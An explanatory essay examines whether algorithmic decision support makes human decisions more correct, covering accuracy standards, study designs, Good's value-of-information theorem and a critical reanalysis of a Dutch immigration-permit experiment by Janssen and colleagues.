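# Does algorithmic decision support make human decisions more correct?

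## What decision support is and when a decision counts as correct

Algorithmic decision support is software that analyses a case and gives a recommendation, score or other assessment to a person, who makes the final decision. A judge may see a risk score before ruling on a defendant's release, and a radiologist may see a scan on which software has circled suspicious spots. Governments hope such systems will make decisions faster and more accurate. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) stated the hope for accuracy as the first hypothesis of an experiment on Dutch immigration cases: "The use of algorithms will result in more correct decisions."

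Whether decision support makes decisions more correct depends on the comparison. An official may decide better with the software's advice than without it, but still do worse than the software alone. An agency that has to keep an official in charge mostly needs to know whether advice improves the official's decisions, while an agency that is free to automate also needs to know whether an advised official decides better than the software alone.

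### Who decides and who advises

A homeowner who wants to add a dormer window applies to the town for a permit. Under full automation, software processes the application and issues the permit or the refusal, and no official opens the file unless the homeowner complains. Under decision support, the same software may reach the same verdict, but an official receives it as a suggestion and must then grant or refuse the permit. A system in which a person must make or confirm each decision is called a human-in-the-loop system. The distinction is less clear in a busy office, because an official who confirms four hundred suggestions a day and rejects none is making those decisions only formally.

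The oldest kind of decision support uses business rules, which are explicit if-then statements that people write from law or policy. For the dormer, a rule might be "if the window faces the street and the street lies in the protected centre, refuse". The official can read the rule to see why the system made its suggestion. Janssen and colleagues report that several Dutch municipalities and the national immigration service use such systems. Their weakness is in the translation from statute to rule. Legislators write in general terms, so somebody has to interpret the text before coding it, and the system makes wrong suggestions when an exception applies that nobody thought to code.

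Machine learning software derives its recommendations from patterns in past applications and officials' decisions on them, rather than from rules written by developers. In the version that Janssen and colleagues showed to participants, the recommendation came with an estimate of its certainty, for example 82 percent for a refusal. Such a system can detect patterns that nobody has written down. However, it also reproduces mistakes and prejudices in the past decisions, handles unusual cases badly, and often gives the official no way to see how it reached its result.

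Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the newest form of decision support. They can process the architect's covering letter as well as the form, and they produce a written recommendation with reasons. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in this role, showing people the model's two most likely answers to a question with a short explanation of each. Language models are products of machine learning, but their use differs enough to justify a separate name. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, of July 2026, makes the same distinctions, with separate categories for expert systems, generative AI and other machine learning in its list of technologies for the bodies that inspect high-risk systems.

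One reason to leave the final decision to a person is that some facts that matter to a case never reach the data. Another is that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions for express consent, contractual necessity and authorisation by law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU AI Act also requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or reverse their output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too heavily.

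Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as asylum and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. High-risk systems for public authorities that are on the market before those dates must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 22 protects people from decisions made by machines alone. Accuracy is not the stated aim of either article, so both could achieve their aims even if human review made the average decision slightly less accurate.

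### Three ways to mark a decision

A decision can be wrong in two ways. A false positive reports a condition that is absent, and a false negative misses one that is present. If the town's software looks for breaches of the building code, a false positive leads the town to refuse a lawful dormer, and a false negative lets an unlawful one through. Janssen and colleagues give the example of a search for a criminal, where a wide search puts innocent people under suspicion but a narrow one lets the guilty go undetected. Whoever sets the threshold chooses between these errors.

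Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, does not show that choice. Suppose two officials each decide a hundred applications and get ninety right, but one refuses ten lawful dormers and the other permits ten unlawful ones. Their accuracy is identical, but residents would hardly consider their work equivalent.

"Correct" means only that a decision matches the standard a study uses, and studies use different standards. The first is the law. In the immigration experiment, a decision to grant or deny a permit counted as correct if it followed the law. This standard suits administrative work because an official's job is to follow the law, but the law does not always give one answer. Janssen and colleagues therefore used only cases in which nobody had contested the decision. This made the marking reliable but left out the disputed cases, in which an official might most want help.

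Researchers can also judge a decision by what happens later, such as whether a patient turns out to have a tumour or a released defendant returns to court. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is affected by luck. A doctor who sends home a patient with a one-in-a-thousand risk has probably decided well, even if that patient falls ill. In some settings, the decision also makes the outcome impossible to observe. If a judge detains a defendant, for example, no one can see whether the defendant would have returned to court.

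Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, put more weight on outcomes than that. They point out that the person who sees the advice is often not the person whose welfare is at stake. A physician sees an alert, for example, but the alert is meant to improve the patient's health. Their approach is to measure the patient's outcome and treat the physician's decision as the path by which advice affects it. The choice of measure matters because software might help doctors name a disease correctly more often but leave patients no better off, if the treatment would have been the same anyway.

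When the law doesn't settle the answer and outcomes are slow or ambiguous, researchers use expert judgment as the standard. For example, a panel of senior radiologists reads a scan, and its verdict counts as the right answer. But experts disagree, and they can all miss the same thing, in which case software that finds it is scored as wrong. The choice of standard can even reverse a result. If the town's officials had refused lawful dormers for years out of habit, and developers trained a system on their decisions, the system would look excellent when judged by a panel of those officials, even though it would be repeating their mistake under the building code.

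### How experimenters isolate the effect of advice

Once researchers have a standard for correct decisions, the cleanest way to measure the effect of advice is to compare separate groups. They randomly assign people to decide alone or with advice, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores. This takes many participants because people vary a good deal in skill, and busy professionals are hard to recruit.

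A cheaper design has the same people decide some cases with advice and others without it, so each person is their own comparison. But experience carries over between cases. A doctor who has seen advice on thirty patients may treat the thirty-first differently even when the screen shows none. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes as people get used to the software.

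Wang and Baiocchi treat the overall effect of advice as the sum of two parts. The immediate effect is what happens when somebody receives advice for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change in someone who has had advice all along. Suppose an alert raises the share of good outcomes by six percentage points on first use, but doctors then learn to click it away, which lowers the share by four. The lasting benefit is two points, while a trial that ended after the first encounter would measure six. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which is how people who have had advice perform once they lose it, compared with people who never had it. They propose estimating all of these effects by giving some decision-makers advice throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping it for the rest at staggered times.

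In the last common design, a person answers a case, sees the advice, and then answers the same case again. Psychologists call the pairing of person and advice-giver a judge-advisor system, a term that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) applies to AI, with the human as the judge. Because experimenters have the first answer, they can see who changed their mind and whether the change was for the better. This makes the design good at detecting over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Experimenters can also add stages. In one of the studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's prediction first and an explanation of it afterwards, which let the experimenters measure the effect of each separately.

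*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that in this design, when the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the advice. The design is also somewhat artificial, since few officials write down a verdict before they open the recommendation. Writing one down may also make them more willing to defend that verdict.

### The arithmetic of advice

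Whatever the design, one piece of bookkeeping links the quality of the algorithm to the quality of the final decision. Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right. Let *r* be the person's accuracy on the cases where the advice is right, and *c* the person's accuracy on the cases where it is wrong. Out of 100 cases, 100*a* come with right advice, and the person gets a share *r* of those correct. The other 100(1 − *a*) come with wrong advice, and the person gets a share *c* of those correct. Adding the two and dividing by 100 gives the person's assisted accuracy:

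assisted accuracy = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)·*c*

This holds by definition and requires no psychological assumptions. In a yes-or-no decision, *c* is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. When there are more than two possible answers, a person who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer.

Augmentation means the assisted person does better than the unaided person. Synergy, which Xu and colleagues call complementarity, means the assisted person does better than both the unaided person and the algorithm alone. Suppose a person working alone gets 75 percent of cases right, and that with advice *r* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.50. Decision support then has a different result with each of three algorithms of different quality.

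| Algorithm's accuracy | Person alone | Person with advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.725 | Harm: worse than deciding alone |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.86 | Synergy: better than either alone |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.9275 | Augmentation only: better than the person, worse than the algorithm |

With these values the formula reduces to 0.50 + 0.45*a*. Setting it equal to 0.75 gives *a* = 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and below that point the person would do better without the software. Setting it equal to *a* gives *a* = 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91, and above that point the software would do better without the person. Synergy is therefore possible only when *a* is between about 0.56 and 0.91.

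The upper limit is easier to understand with an example in which a person corrects half of the algorithm's errors and spoils 5 percent of its correct answers. If the algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases, the person corrects ten errors and spoils four correct answers, which raises the total to 86. If the algorithm is right in 95 cases, the same person corrects two and a half errors on average and spoils nearly five correct answers, so the total falls to about 93.

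The example holds *r* and *c* fixed for simplicity, but in practice both probably change with the algorithm. People who work with a very reliable system may stop checking it, which raises *r* and lowers *c*, and a better system may make subtler mistakes that are harder to catch. The two break-even points are therefore specific to this example.

The overall rate at which people follow advice cannot replace *r* and *c*, because the same rate can produce very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an algorithm that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. If they override it only when it is wrong, they are right 100 percent of the time. If they follow all of its errors and override only correct advice, they are right 33.3 percent of the time. *Supporting Calibrated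 Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* accordingly recommends evaluating responses to correct and incorrect AI output separately.

Xu and colleagues did so for the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. People working alone answered 28.4 percent of them correctly, the model 37.7 percent, and people who saw the model's two likeliest answers 38.3 percent. Seeing those answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Of the overall improvement of 9.9 points, about 6.6 came from questions the model got right and 3.3 from questions it got wrong. This is synergy by the definitions above, but the margin over the model is 0.6 of a percentage point, or less than one of the 122 test questions.

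## The argument that better information produces better decisions

Janssen and colleagues cite only one work for their hypothesis about accuracy, *Big data in the policy cycle* (Höchtl, Parycek and Schöllhammer, 2016), a conceptual article on how governments could use very large datasets to make policy. It contains no experiment and does not study how officials decide individual cases.

### A claim about policymaking

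Höchtl and colleagues start from the policy cycle, a standard model that divides policymaking into stages. A government puts a problem on its agenda, debates the options, writes and adopts a policy, funds it, carries it out and finally evaluates it. Their main proposal is to evaluate at every stage instead of only at the end. Software can now process results as they come in, so a government could find and fix problems early. For example, a ministry might check almost in real time whether a new redistributive tax code has the desired effect, and amend it if not.

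The claim about information appears twice. In a section on data, it reads: "The more quality and accurate information is available, the better the decisions will be." A warning follows, taken from a business article, that the benefit comes from diverse data and from skills and processes that keep people from being overwhelmed by it. One example is Netflix's contest to improve its film recommendations, in which the winning team brought in outside data. But in that contest a computer made the predictions, and nobody had to weigh its advice against their own judgment.

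They repeat the claim at the start of their discussion of the policy cycle, this time about "high-quality" information, and again cite no study for it. They do cite a study for the exception that follows, which is that decisions get worse when the amount of information grows but its quality does not. They attribute this to people failing to separate relevant facts from noise, while each added item makes the decision more complex and slower.

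They concede in their conclusion that they "lack empirical data" and that continuous evaluation has not yet passed a test in practice. The claim is therefore a plausible starting assumption, but it is not evidence that advice improves decisions.

### More information without more quality

The exception comes from a 1987 consumer research experiment by Kevin Lane Keller and Richard Staelin, which treated the quantity and quality of information as separate influences on a choice. According to *Staelin Richard*, an online profile of the second author, they defined quality as how well the available facts help people judge what an option is really worth to them. An additional fact usually raises both quantity and quality. Overload begins when the harm from the added quantity exceeds the benefit from the added quality. Keller and Staelin derived a function for this relationship, and their data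 supported it.

Their definition exposes a weakness in Höchtl and colleagues' claim. If "high-quality" means "useful for the decision", then more high-quality information improves decisions almost by definition. That leaves open whether a particular piece of information, such as an algorithm's recommendation, is useful to the person who receives it.

Meyer and Johnson (1989) soon disputed the experiment in *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models*. They accepted that separating quality from quantity was valuable, but argued that the data did not clearly demonstrate overload. They wrote that Keller and Staelin's method could have produced similar results even if consumers had an unlimited ability to process information.

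An experimenter can use a linear model to decide which option was best for a consumer, scoring each option by a weighted sum of its features. But a house buyer might want a garden only if there is no balcony, and a weighted sum cannot represent that preference. The more features the experimenter lists, the more such combinations the sum may miss. The buyer's choices then appear to get worse as information increases, even if every choice was right for the buyer. Keller and Staelin replied in the same issue of the journal with *Assessing Biases in Measuring Decision Effectiveness and Information Overload* (1989).

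Other evidence on overload is mixed. In the experiments in *Consumer Choice and Information* (Grether and Wilde 1984), people screened out irrelevant information quite well. The quality of their choices depended on the number of features they cared about, and there was only weak evidence of overload when that number was high. This is mildly reassuring for decision support, since an official may be able to skip a useless line on the screen with little effect on the decision.

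Research on financial judgments is less reassuring, and it is closer to official work because people have to assess a file. Hwang, Lin and Lin's *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality* pooled 31 experiments on predicting bankruptcy and found that both repeated information and more diverse information made decisions worse. The finding on diversity casts doubt on the recommendation by Höchtl and colleagues to use diverse data. Hartmann and Weißenberger's review of accounting studies found that as people receive more information, they use a smaller share of it and agree less with one another, and their confidence becomes a poorer guide to their accuracy.

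An algorithmic recommendation can relieve information overload as well as add to it. It is one more item in the file, but it can also condense forty pages into one line, which would supply the kind of filter that Höchtl and colleagues find missing. The gain depends on whether the official can safely read less as a result. If the official must still check all forty pages, the recommendation adds to the reading.

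### From policies to single cases

According to Janssen and colleagues, a key premise of the field is that better information leads to better decisions. They add that reality is "more cumbersome", because critics fault algorithms for bias and for handling variety poorly. But their hypothesis predicts more correct decisions from "the use of algorithms", whether the algorithms are good or bad. It leaves out the quality of the information and the exception about quantity.

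Algorithmic decision support also provides a different kind of information. An up-to-date census tells a minister something new about the population, whereas the word "refuse" on an official's screen is a conclusion drawn from facts, many of which may already be in the official's file. The recommendation can still help without adding a new fact, for instance by reminding the official of an overlooked rule.

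Moving to single cases also removes the feedback. For Höchtl and colleagues, much of the benefit comes from seeing early that a policy is failing and changing it. An official may hear about a wrongly refused dormer if the homeowner appeals, but may never find out about one that was wrongly permitted. Without feedback, the official has to judge the advice correctly when deciding.

That judgment requires some understanding of the problem. *Impact of information quality and decision-maker quality on decision quality* (Raghunathan, 1999) examines the role of this understanding using a theoretical model and a simulation. As Janssen and colleagues summarise it, decisions improve if the decision-maker understands the problem and how its variables relate. They use this to support a separate hypothesis, that experienced people make more correct decisions than inexperienced ones. It also bears on their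 hypothesis about algorithms, because it suggests that the same information can help one official more than another.

Better information can make decisions worse if the person using it misreads it. As an extreme example, suppose the town must refuse a dormer in the protected centre and allow it elsewhere, but an official misreads the map's legend and swaps the protected and unprotected zones. The official then decides wrongly whenever the map is right. If the map places 60 percent of houses correctly, the official decides 40 percent of cases correctly. If the town buys a map that is right for 90 percent of houses, the official's accuracy falls to 10 percent.

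### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

Decision theory supports this argument more strongly than either article does. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who reasons ideally never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives a version of the theorem under the heading "More information always helps".

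The proof is short. Let *U*(*a*) be the value of taking action *a*, which depends on facts the person does not know for certain, and let E stand for the average the person expects. Call the best action on present knowledge *a*₀. If the person first receives a message *e*, the best action may be a different one, *a*ₑ. Since *a*ₑ is the best action given the message, it is at least as good as *a*₀ given that message:

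E[*U*(*a*ₑ) | *e*] ≥ E[*U*(*a*₀) | *e*]

This holds for every possible message. Now weight each message by its probability P(*e*) and add them up:

Σ P(*e*) · E[*U*(*a*ₑ) | *e*] ≥ Σ P(*e*) · E[*U*(*a*₀) | *e*] = E[*U*(*a*₀)]

The left side is what the person expects from looking first, and the right side is what the person expects from deciding now. The left side is at least as large because someone who has read a message can still do what they would have done without it. The two sides are equal if *a*₀ remains a best choice whatever the message is. If some message with a positive probability would make another action strictly better, looking first is strictly better.

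If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected value of a decision is the probability that it is correct. Suppose 75 of every 100 dormer applications are lawful, and the official cannot tell from the file which ones. The official's best policy is to grant all 100, which is correct 75 times. Suppose the official then gets advice from software that is right 80 percent of the time, on lawful and unlawful plans alike. It recommends granting 65 applications, of which 60 are lawful, and refusing 35, of which 20 are unlawful. In both groups the recommendation is more likely right than wrong, so the ideal official follows it and gets 80 cases right.

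Software that is right only 60 percent of the time recommends refusing 45 applications, 30 of which are lawful. The ideal official therefore ignores its recommendations, grants every application as before, and still gets 75 right, so the advice neither helps nor harms. An official who trusted the software completely would get only 60 right.

The theorem applies to synergy as well as augmentation. An ideal official who has both the file and the advice expects to do at least as well as the software alone, because the official could always copy it, and at least as well as without advice, because the official could always ignore the advice. If advised people reliably do worse than either benchmark, at least one condition of the theorem has failed. Doing strictly better than both requires some cases in which the official's own knowledge gives a good reason to overrule the software, and others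 in which the advice gives a good reason to overrule the official's own judgment.

The theorem does not rank different kinds of advice. The statistician David Blackwell had shown in the early 1950s that one source is at least as good as another for every decision-maker only if adding random noise to its messages could reproduce the other source. A more accurate source does not necessarily meet this condition. For example, one program might catch every unlawful dormer but also flag many lawful ones, while another catches half of the unlawful ones and flags no lawful ones. Neither program is better for every town, because towns differ in which error they consider worse.

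### The conditions behind the theorem

Good's ideal reasoner assigns a probability to every relevant possibility, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further requirements. The reasoner must be dynamically consistent, meaning they later carry out the plan that looked best beforehand. The probabilities must be well-behaved, which includes adding up to one. Choosing an action must not change the probabilities of the relevant facts.

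That last requirement is easy to meet when the standard is the law, because an official's ruling does not change whether a submitted plan breaches the building code. It is harder to meet when the standard is a later outcome, since police patrols sent to a street where software predicts burglaries may prevent them. Savage's decision theory, which Good used, avoids the problem by assuming that the uncertain facts do not depend on the action. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions.

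Officials seldom have exact probabilities either. An official may be able to say only that a plan is 60 to 80 percent likely to be lawful. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible theories of how to decide with such imprecise beliefs, Good's result no longer holds in general. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that advice will not harm these officials, although this does not show that advice usually harms them.

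The theorem also assumes that examining evidence takes no time, money or effort. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves a general version of the theorem and notes that, under this assumption, people will want to inspect more and more information. In an office, spending ten minutes on one recommendation leaves ten minutes less for other files, so advice can improve one decision and worsen another.

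Finally, the theorem is about what people expect based on their own probabilities, which may be wrong. The official with the misread map would expect to gain from a better map. Advice can raise the share of decisions that are actually correct only if the official's beliefs about how often it is right, and in which cases, are roughly accurate.

### The argument in three premises

Neither article spells out the steps from advice to better decisions in practice, but the argument needs three premises:

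- Novelty: the advice adds something that the person lacks.
- Weighting: the person gives the advice the weight it deserves.
- Transfer: gains measured in an experiment carry over to real work.

The novelty and weighting premises together imply that advice improves decisions in the setting where researchers test it. The transfer premise extends this conclusion to offices, courts and hospitals. Each condition of the theorem supports at least one of these three premises.

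| Condition | Premise it supports | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Some message would change the best choice | Novelty | The software repeats what the file shows, or is too weak to outweigh it |
| The person has accurate beliefs about the advice and updates by Bayes' rule | Weighting | The official treats software that is right 60 percent of the time as nearly infallible |
| The person then chooses the best action | Weighting | The official defends a first answer, or confirms the advice to save effort |
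| The advice is free | Weighting and transfer | Reading the advice takes time from the file or from other cases |
| Decisions leave the relevant facts unchanged | Transfer | A decision changes the outcome that the software predicted |

New information improves a decision only if it is strong enough to change which option is best. The software that was right 60 percent of the time gave the official some new information, since a plan it recommended refusing was more likely to be unlawful than the average plan. But the official's best decision was the same whatever the software recommended.

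Höchtl and colleagues describe software the US Army was testing to search government, commercial and social media data about applicants. In 21.7 percent of cases, it revealed important information that the applicant had not disclosed, such as drug abuse or serious financial problems. An interviewer would probably not have had those facts. However, the figure does not measure how many of these discoveries changed a decision, or whether the changed decisions were better.

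The weighting premise, by contrast, is stronger than the conclusion requires. Advice raises accuracy whenever it turns more wrong answers into right ones than right answers into wrong ones. If an official follows a random half of the 35 recommendations to refuse from the software that was right 80 percent of the time, the official gets 77.5 cases right on average. That is less than the 80 from following all of them, but more than the 75 without advice. Doing the same with the weaker software lowers the total to 67.5. People can therefore benefit from good advice even when they use it poorly, but weak advice is safe only for someone who knows how weak it is.

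Good advice can also make no difference. Höchtl and colleagues observe that politicians tend to accept evidence when it fits their argument and reject it when it does not. An official who treated recommendations that way would follow only those that matched a decision they had already made, so their accuracy would stay at 75 percent however good the software was.

The theorem supports the transfer premise least, because it concerns a single decision by a single reasoner. An experimenter can make its conditions easier to meet by giving participants time to read the advice and choosing cases whose answers are already fixed, but offices may not offer the same conditions. Hartmann and Weißenberger found that people tend to decide more accurately when they have more time, so a gain measured without time pressure may shrink under a heavy caseload. The advice may also be worse. Höchtl and colleagues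 attribute 80 to 90 percent of failed government technology projects to departments that were unwilling or unable to share data. A permit system that performs well in a test with complete records may give poorer recommendations if the heritage office does not share its list of protected buildings.

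## The immigration experiment that tested the hypothesis

Janssen and colleagues tested the hypothesis by asking people to decide applications for asylum or a residence permit in the Netherlands. Participants made more correct decisions with software advice than without it, even though half of the advice was wrong. It is not obvious why such advice would help, since a coin toss is also right half the time on a question with two possible answers.

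### Thirty applications and two kinds of software

The cases were modelled on the work of the Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND), which began using an automated decision system in 2010 and publishes much about its procedures. Each case described an applicant by attributes such as country of origin, age, profession, income and reason for coming, and, where relevant, religion and political convictions. Participants had to grant or refuse each application. They could not set a case aside for further investigation, which annoyed some of them.

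All participants received instructions and the applicable law before they started. They decided cases under three conditions:

- No advice: the participant saw only the case and an explanation of how to decide it.
- Business rules: the participant also saw a suggestion, and could look up the rules and input data behind it.
- Machine learning: the participant saw a suggestion and a figure for its certainty, but no reasons.

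Simple and difficult cases came in random order, and nobody learned during the session whether a decision had been correct.

The researchers used the IND's rules as input for both systems and made sure that both would make mistakes. Some cases contained exceptions that no rule covered, or wording too ambiguous for the rules to be applied. The machine learning system had learned partly from faulty data and missed subtle differences between cases. The researchers also entered some incorrect data, which produced mistakes ranging from obvious to complex. Half of each system's suggestions were wrong. The researchers told participants something about how the algorithms worked, but not how often they failed.

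An error rate of one half is unusually high. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, used simulated advice that was wrong 25 percent of the time, a rate also used in earlier experiments. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that critics could call their own experiment "a setup for making wrong decisions".

The machine learning condition also didn't match anything in the agency's practice, and still doesn't. In *How does the IND use artificial intelligence (AI)?*, the IND describes software with fixed rules that speeds up administrative and repetitive tasks, while staff decide every application. About 100 employees have been testing an AI assistant called Robin since the summer of 2026, but they may not use it for decisions. Asylum officers also have a tool called Case Matcher. According to the master's thesis *Algorithmic Governance* (2025), it lets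 them consult similar older cases for comparison when making decisions.

### Students as officials

The researchers could not recruit enough IND officials for a statistical test. Most participants were students in master's programmes oriented toward government work, and nearly all were between 22 and 30. A few civil servants from a large administrative organisation also took part. Their results gave no reason to think officials would respond differently from students, but the group was too small to establish that they would respond the same way.

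The article counts participants as experienced if they had applied for a Dutch residence permit, as the international students had, not if they had worked as officials. These students had probably studied the requirements carefully, since their own permits depended on it, but they had not judged anyone else's application. About a quarter of all the students said they had worked in public administration, but this did not affect how they were grouped. Any difference between the two groups could also come from other differences between international and Dutch students.

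### Four hypotheses and the scores

The experiment tested the accuracy hypothesis together with three others:

- Type: different types of algorithm lead to different decisions on the same cases.
- Transparency: people make more correct decisions with a transparent algorithm than with an opaque one.
- Experience: experienced people make more correct decisions than inexperienced people.

Business rules served as the transparent algorithm and machine learning as the opaque one. Janssen and colleagues report that the results confirmed all four hypotheses. The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30, with percentages.

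| Participants | No advice | Machine learning | Business rules | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 (70.7%) | 23.13 (77.1%) | 24.33 (81.1%) | 22.89 (76.3%) |
| Experienced | 25.20 (84.0%) | 26.17 (87.2%) | 27.27 (90.9%) | 26.21 (87.4%) |
| Everyone | 23.20 (77.3%) | 24.65 (82.2%) | 25.80 (86.0%) | 24.55 (81.8%) |

Machine learning advice raised the average by 1.45 cases, or 4.8 percentage points, and business rules raised it by 2.60 cases, or 8.7 points. Both groups did better with machine learning than alone, and better still with rules. This is augmentation, and formally also synergy, because advised participants beat both unaided participants and the software. But the researchers fixed the software's accuracy at 50 percent, so it was easy to beat.

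Scores also varied less with advice. Their variance was 15.69 without advice, 9.04 with machine learning and 8.30 with rules. Janssen and colleagues conclude that algorithms help people make more consistent decisions. However, the variance of total scores measures only how similar participants were in the number of cases they got right, not whether they made the same decisions. Two officials who each decide 24 of 30 cases correctly may be wrong about entirely different applicants. Some of the decline may also be due to the maximum score of 30, since scores have less room to vary as they approach it.

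### Advice that is right half the time

Suppose 15 of the 30 applications should be granted and 15 refused. If 10 of the software's 15 correct suggestions are to grant, the other 5 are to refuse. The software therefore also recommends granting 10 applications that should be refused, so half of its 20 recommendations to grant are wrong. Whenever half of the applications deserve a permit and half of the suggestions are right, a suggestion on its own gives no information about whether an application should be granted.

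An uneven mix of applications that should be granted and refused can change this. If 20 of 30 applications should be granted, the software could be right about all 10 that should be refused and only 5 of the 20 that should be granted. It would still be right 15 times, but every recommendation to grant would be correct. Janssen and colleagues do not report how many of their applications deserved a permit, so it is unclear whether the suggestions were informative in this way.

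Because half of the software's suggestions were wrong, copying them would have lowered participants' scores. A participant who is right 77 percent of the time alone, and who copies the suggestion in a random fifth of cases, would be right about 72 percent of the time. Participants improved instead, so they must have gained from something other than the suggested answers alone.

The business rules may have helped because they restate the law in if-then form and participants could read them. Someone who ignored every suggestion could still have used the rules as a checklist, and someone who noticed a wrong input could have applied the rule again with the right one. Participants without advice had the law, but the article does not mention that they saw the rules. A further condition that displayed the rules without a suggestion would have shown how much of the 8.7 points came from the advice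 and how much from a convenient summary of the law.

The machine learning software gave participants no rules to read, so its gain of 4.8 points needs another explanation. The certainty figures may have helped if they were lower for wrong suggestions than for right ones, but the article does not report whether they were. Participants may also have recognised cases where the software was likely to be wrong. It tended to fail on exceptions and subtle distinctions, so a participant who noticed an unusual case could have decided it alone and followed the software on the ordinary ones. The suggestions would then have been useful even though half of them were wrong.

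Another possibility is that advice made participants pay more attention. A suggestion that contradicts a first impression is a reason to reread the file, and people may try harder when they believe a system is helping them. Experiments with sham AI, in which participants are led to believe that a nonexistent AI is helping them, give a rough idea of how much that belief alone can improve performance. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, had people identify letters that appeared for a twentieth of a second. Participants were right 90.07 percent of the time when they thought an AI was adapting the pace of the task to their stress, and 89.35 percent of the time when they thought it was switched off. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, told 28 people that AI was assisting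 their computer mouse. They expected to do better with it, but their speed and accuracy did not measurably change.

These effects are much smaller than 4.8 points, but they do not rule out attention as an explanation, because there is little to reconsider when recognising a letter or clicking on a target, whereas rereading an asylum file can help.

Practice could also have affected the results. Some participants said they had learned during the experiment, but the researchers did not analyse whether scores rose over time. Kloft and colleagues found an improvement of 0.84 points between the first and second halves of a much simpler task. If the three conditions in the immigration experiment were thoroughly mixed, practice would have raised scores equally in all of them. The article says that the sequence of decisions was random, but it does not describe how the conditions were ordered.

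The experiment therefore supports the accuracy hypothesis more than it supports the argument behind it. Höchtl and colleagues' claim was about high-quality information, and suggestions that are wrong half the time do not qualify. Better software would probably have helped even more if participants did better on cases with right advice than on cases with wrong advice, because it would have given them more of the cases they handle well. Checking this would require their scores on each kind of case.

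### How many wrong suggestions participants accepted

Janssen and colleagues do not report those scores, but the totals limit what they could be. With machine learning, participants decided an average of 24.65 of the 30 cases correctly, and the advice was right in 15. Even if they got all 15 of those right, they must have averaged 9.65 correct decisions in the 15 cases with wrong advice, or 64 percent. The same calculation for business rules gives a minimum of 10.80 out of 15, or 72 percent.

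These are the lowest possible figures. If participants also rejected some right suggestions, they must have rejected more of the wrong ones to reach the same total of correct decisions. At the opposite extreme, they would have rejected every wrong suggestion and accepted only 64 or 72 percent of the right ones. The researchers write that participants missed several errors in both conditions, which rules out this extreme, but the totals do not show where the true values lie between the two limits.

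Advised participants got 64 percent of cases right when the advice was wrong, while unaided participants got 77 percent of all cases right. This gap does not show that wrong advice misled people, because the researchers put the errors into cases with exceptions and ambiguous wording, which were probably harder than average for everyone. Unaided participants may also have got 64 percent of those cases right, and about 90 percent of the rest. Measuring the harm from wrong advice would require comparing how advised and unaided people did on the cases where the advice was wrong.

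The missing figures also matter for the transparency hypothesis. Janssen and colleagues infer from the higher total score with business rules that participants found more mistakes in the rules' suggestions than in those from machine learning. But people can score higher in total while detecting fewer errors. Suppose people using rules accept all the right advice and reject 72 percent of the wrong advice, while people using machine learning accept 84 percent of the right advice and reject 80 percent of the wrong. The totals would be 86 and 82 percent, as in the experiment, although the machine learning group would have caught more errors.

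The comparison is also weakened because the two systems made different errors, though the same number of them. An exception missing from the code may be easier to notice than a subtle confusion between two similar cases, whether or not the software displays its reasoning. Only the machine learning screen showed a certainty figure, so the screens also differed in more than transparency.

Most of the decisions on each application were correct, so a majority vote among all participants would have decided every application correctly. This supports the article's recommendation that more than one person take part in such decisions. However, an immigration service can't assign sixty people to every application, and the article does not show how well a panel of two or three would do.

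### Checking the statistics

With only sixty scores per condition, the differences could in principle be due to chance. The article tests this with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation between groups by a measure of random variation. The larger this ratio, called *F*, the harder it is to explain the differences by chance. The article reports an *F* of 421.42 for experience and 86.42 for the three conditions, which are extraordinarily high values for differences of a few cases.

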